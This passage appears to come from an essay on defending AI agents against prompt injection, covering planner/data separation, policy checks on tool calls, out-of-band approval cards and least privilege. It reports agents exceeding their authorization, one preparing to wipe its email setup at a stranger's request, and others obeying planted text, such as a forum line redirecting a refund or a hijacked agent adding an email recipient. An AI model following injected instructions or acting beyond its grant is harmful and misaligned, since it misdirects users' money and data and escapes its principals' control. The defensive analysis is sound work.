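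Besides rejecting forged permissions, an agent needs to know what to do when a permission might be real. Fable referred all 13 cases to a human under the stricter of two sets of instructions, but none of the seven cases under the other set. The human could have confirmed a genuine permission. A good ranking rule needs to include referral to a human, although each referral takes up someone's time.

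A stronger defense prevents untrusted text from choosing actions at all. CaMeL, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, separates planning from the processing of data. Applied to the refund, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planner sees only the customer's request and writes the steps: find the fee, cancel K7Q2ZX, and refund the original card.
2. A separate component reads the forum page and returns the fee as a value.
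3. An interpreter carries out the steps, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the rules before every tool call.

The stranger's sentence about a new card never reaches the planner, so the sentence cannot add a step. False data on the page can still mislead the assistant. For example, a false fee could lead it to cancel at a bad time.

This design makes the agent less flexible, because many useful tasks require it to revise its plan after reading something. If an employee tells an agent to work through her manager's task list, for example, the agent has to take instructions from the data it reads. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the user authorize such a source in advance for a limited set of actions. Another system, Fides, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and tracks those labels as the agent works. Somebody still has to decide when low-trust data may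 affect a protected action, and every exception gives an attacker another opportunity.

### Checking each call against the grant

Even if a model has accepted a planted instruction, ordinary code can compare each tool call with what the user allowed. Progent, also in the survey, checks a call's details against a policy and requires approval before anyone widens the policy. The policy check would have stopped the payment to the stranger's card.

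An agent's call has to be compared with the permissions the user granted, not only with the user's goal. Task Shield, another system Zhou and Zhang describe, checks whether a call contributes to the user's task. Sending the airline a doctor's letter could pass that check because it might help the customer get a larger refund, even if she hasn't agreed to disclose her illness.

The tests of Omega showed that such checks can stop attacks without fully restoring the agent's usefulness. An agent that spends its effort on forbidden steps may never take the permitted one.

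### Asking the principal through another channel

If an action exceeds the authority an agent was granted, the agent can ask its principal for approval, but this only works if it asks the right person. Ash asked for confirmation before wiping its email setup to protect a stranger's secret, but it asked the stranger. Doug and Mira made a subtler mistake when a researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents rightly suspected a trick, but they checked by asking that Discord account, and a thief using it would also have reassured them. They also dismissed every other proof the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost the account could not have regained their trust.

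*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful confirmation. A compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that follows. The paper's system sends each proposed call to a separate gateway, which writes an approval card from the call's actual details. The user signs the card with a key on her phone, and the gateway carries out only that call.

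In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to her boss, and a hijacked agent secretly adds another recipient. In a test, 15 language models acting as approvers all approved the request when shown the agent's own description, but all refused when shown the gateway's card, which listed both recipients.

They then replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent requested the attacker's action but described it as the user's. A simulated approver compared each request with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% when the gateway did. Those 3% were actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval. The card also showed the agent's explanation, and an approver who trusted it still failed 54% of the time when the gateway wrote the description.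 Removing the explanation cut that to 5%.

Across a wider set of requests, the 15 models caught 30% of attacks when using the agent's descriptions and 98% when using the cards. With the cards, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, compared with none with the descriptions. The experiment's use of placeholder text instead of real messages triggered most of these refusals. Excluding those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

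The phone itself made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer, which is unsurprising because the experiments never tampered with the computer's display. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a busy customer would notice an extra recipient. When the experiments simulated an approver worn down by repeated requests, about half of the attacks still got through.

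### Whether narrow scopes make hijacking tolerable

No defense reliably stops a model from following the wrong person, so some engineers would rather limit what it can do. Ibrahim and Li argue that the system itself should enforce least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, instead of relying on the model's behavior. A hijacked agent with little authority should not be able to do much harm.

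Limiting an agent's permissions to its task works well when the attacker wants something outside that task. An assistant that can only cancel booking K7Q2ZX and refund the original card can't pay a stranger, even if it reads instructions to do so. At worst, it cancels a trip the customer wanted to keep.

The service or another program outside the model has to enforce the limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks based on real incidents and found that agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of delegated tasks. Ordinary pressures caused more of these violations than malicious injections did, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce them. An agent may therefore ignore a narrow scope that exists only in its instructions, even when nobody is attacking it. Asking the principal before finishing could help the agent stay within its scope.

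Narrow scopes protect much less when the harmful action needs the same permission as the useful one. Claudius had to be able to set prices, so the journalists could bankrupt the shop without making Claudius exceed its authority. The $80 limit applied only to purchases, so it didn't stop Claudius from giving things away. A minimum price enforced by the checkout would have been more useful, but it would also have blocked some legitimate promotions.

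Private information is even harder to protect by limiting permissions. An assistant that answers email needs permission to read messages and send replies, which is enough to leak the owner's secrets. The airline can reverse a mistaken cancellation, but Jarvis's owner could not have made the researcher forget a Social Security number. Separating data from instructions and checking the recipient of each message help more here than removing a few unused permissions.

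Losses can also add up when each customer has a low limit, because a single planted page may reach many agents. If 10,000 assistants read it and each sends a stranger $50, the total loss is $500,000, even though every payment is within its limit. The airline would also need a limit across customers, such as a pause when refunds from many unrelated bookings suddenly start going to the same card.
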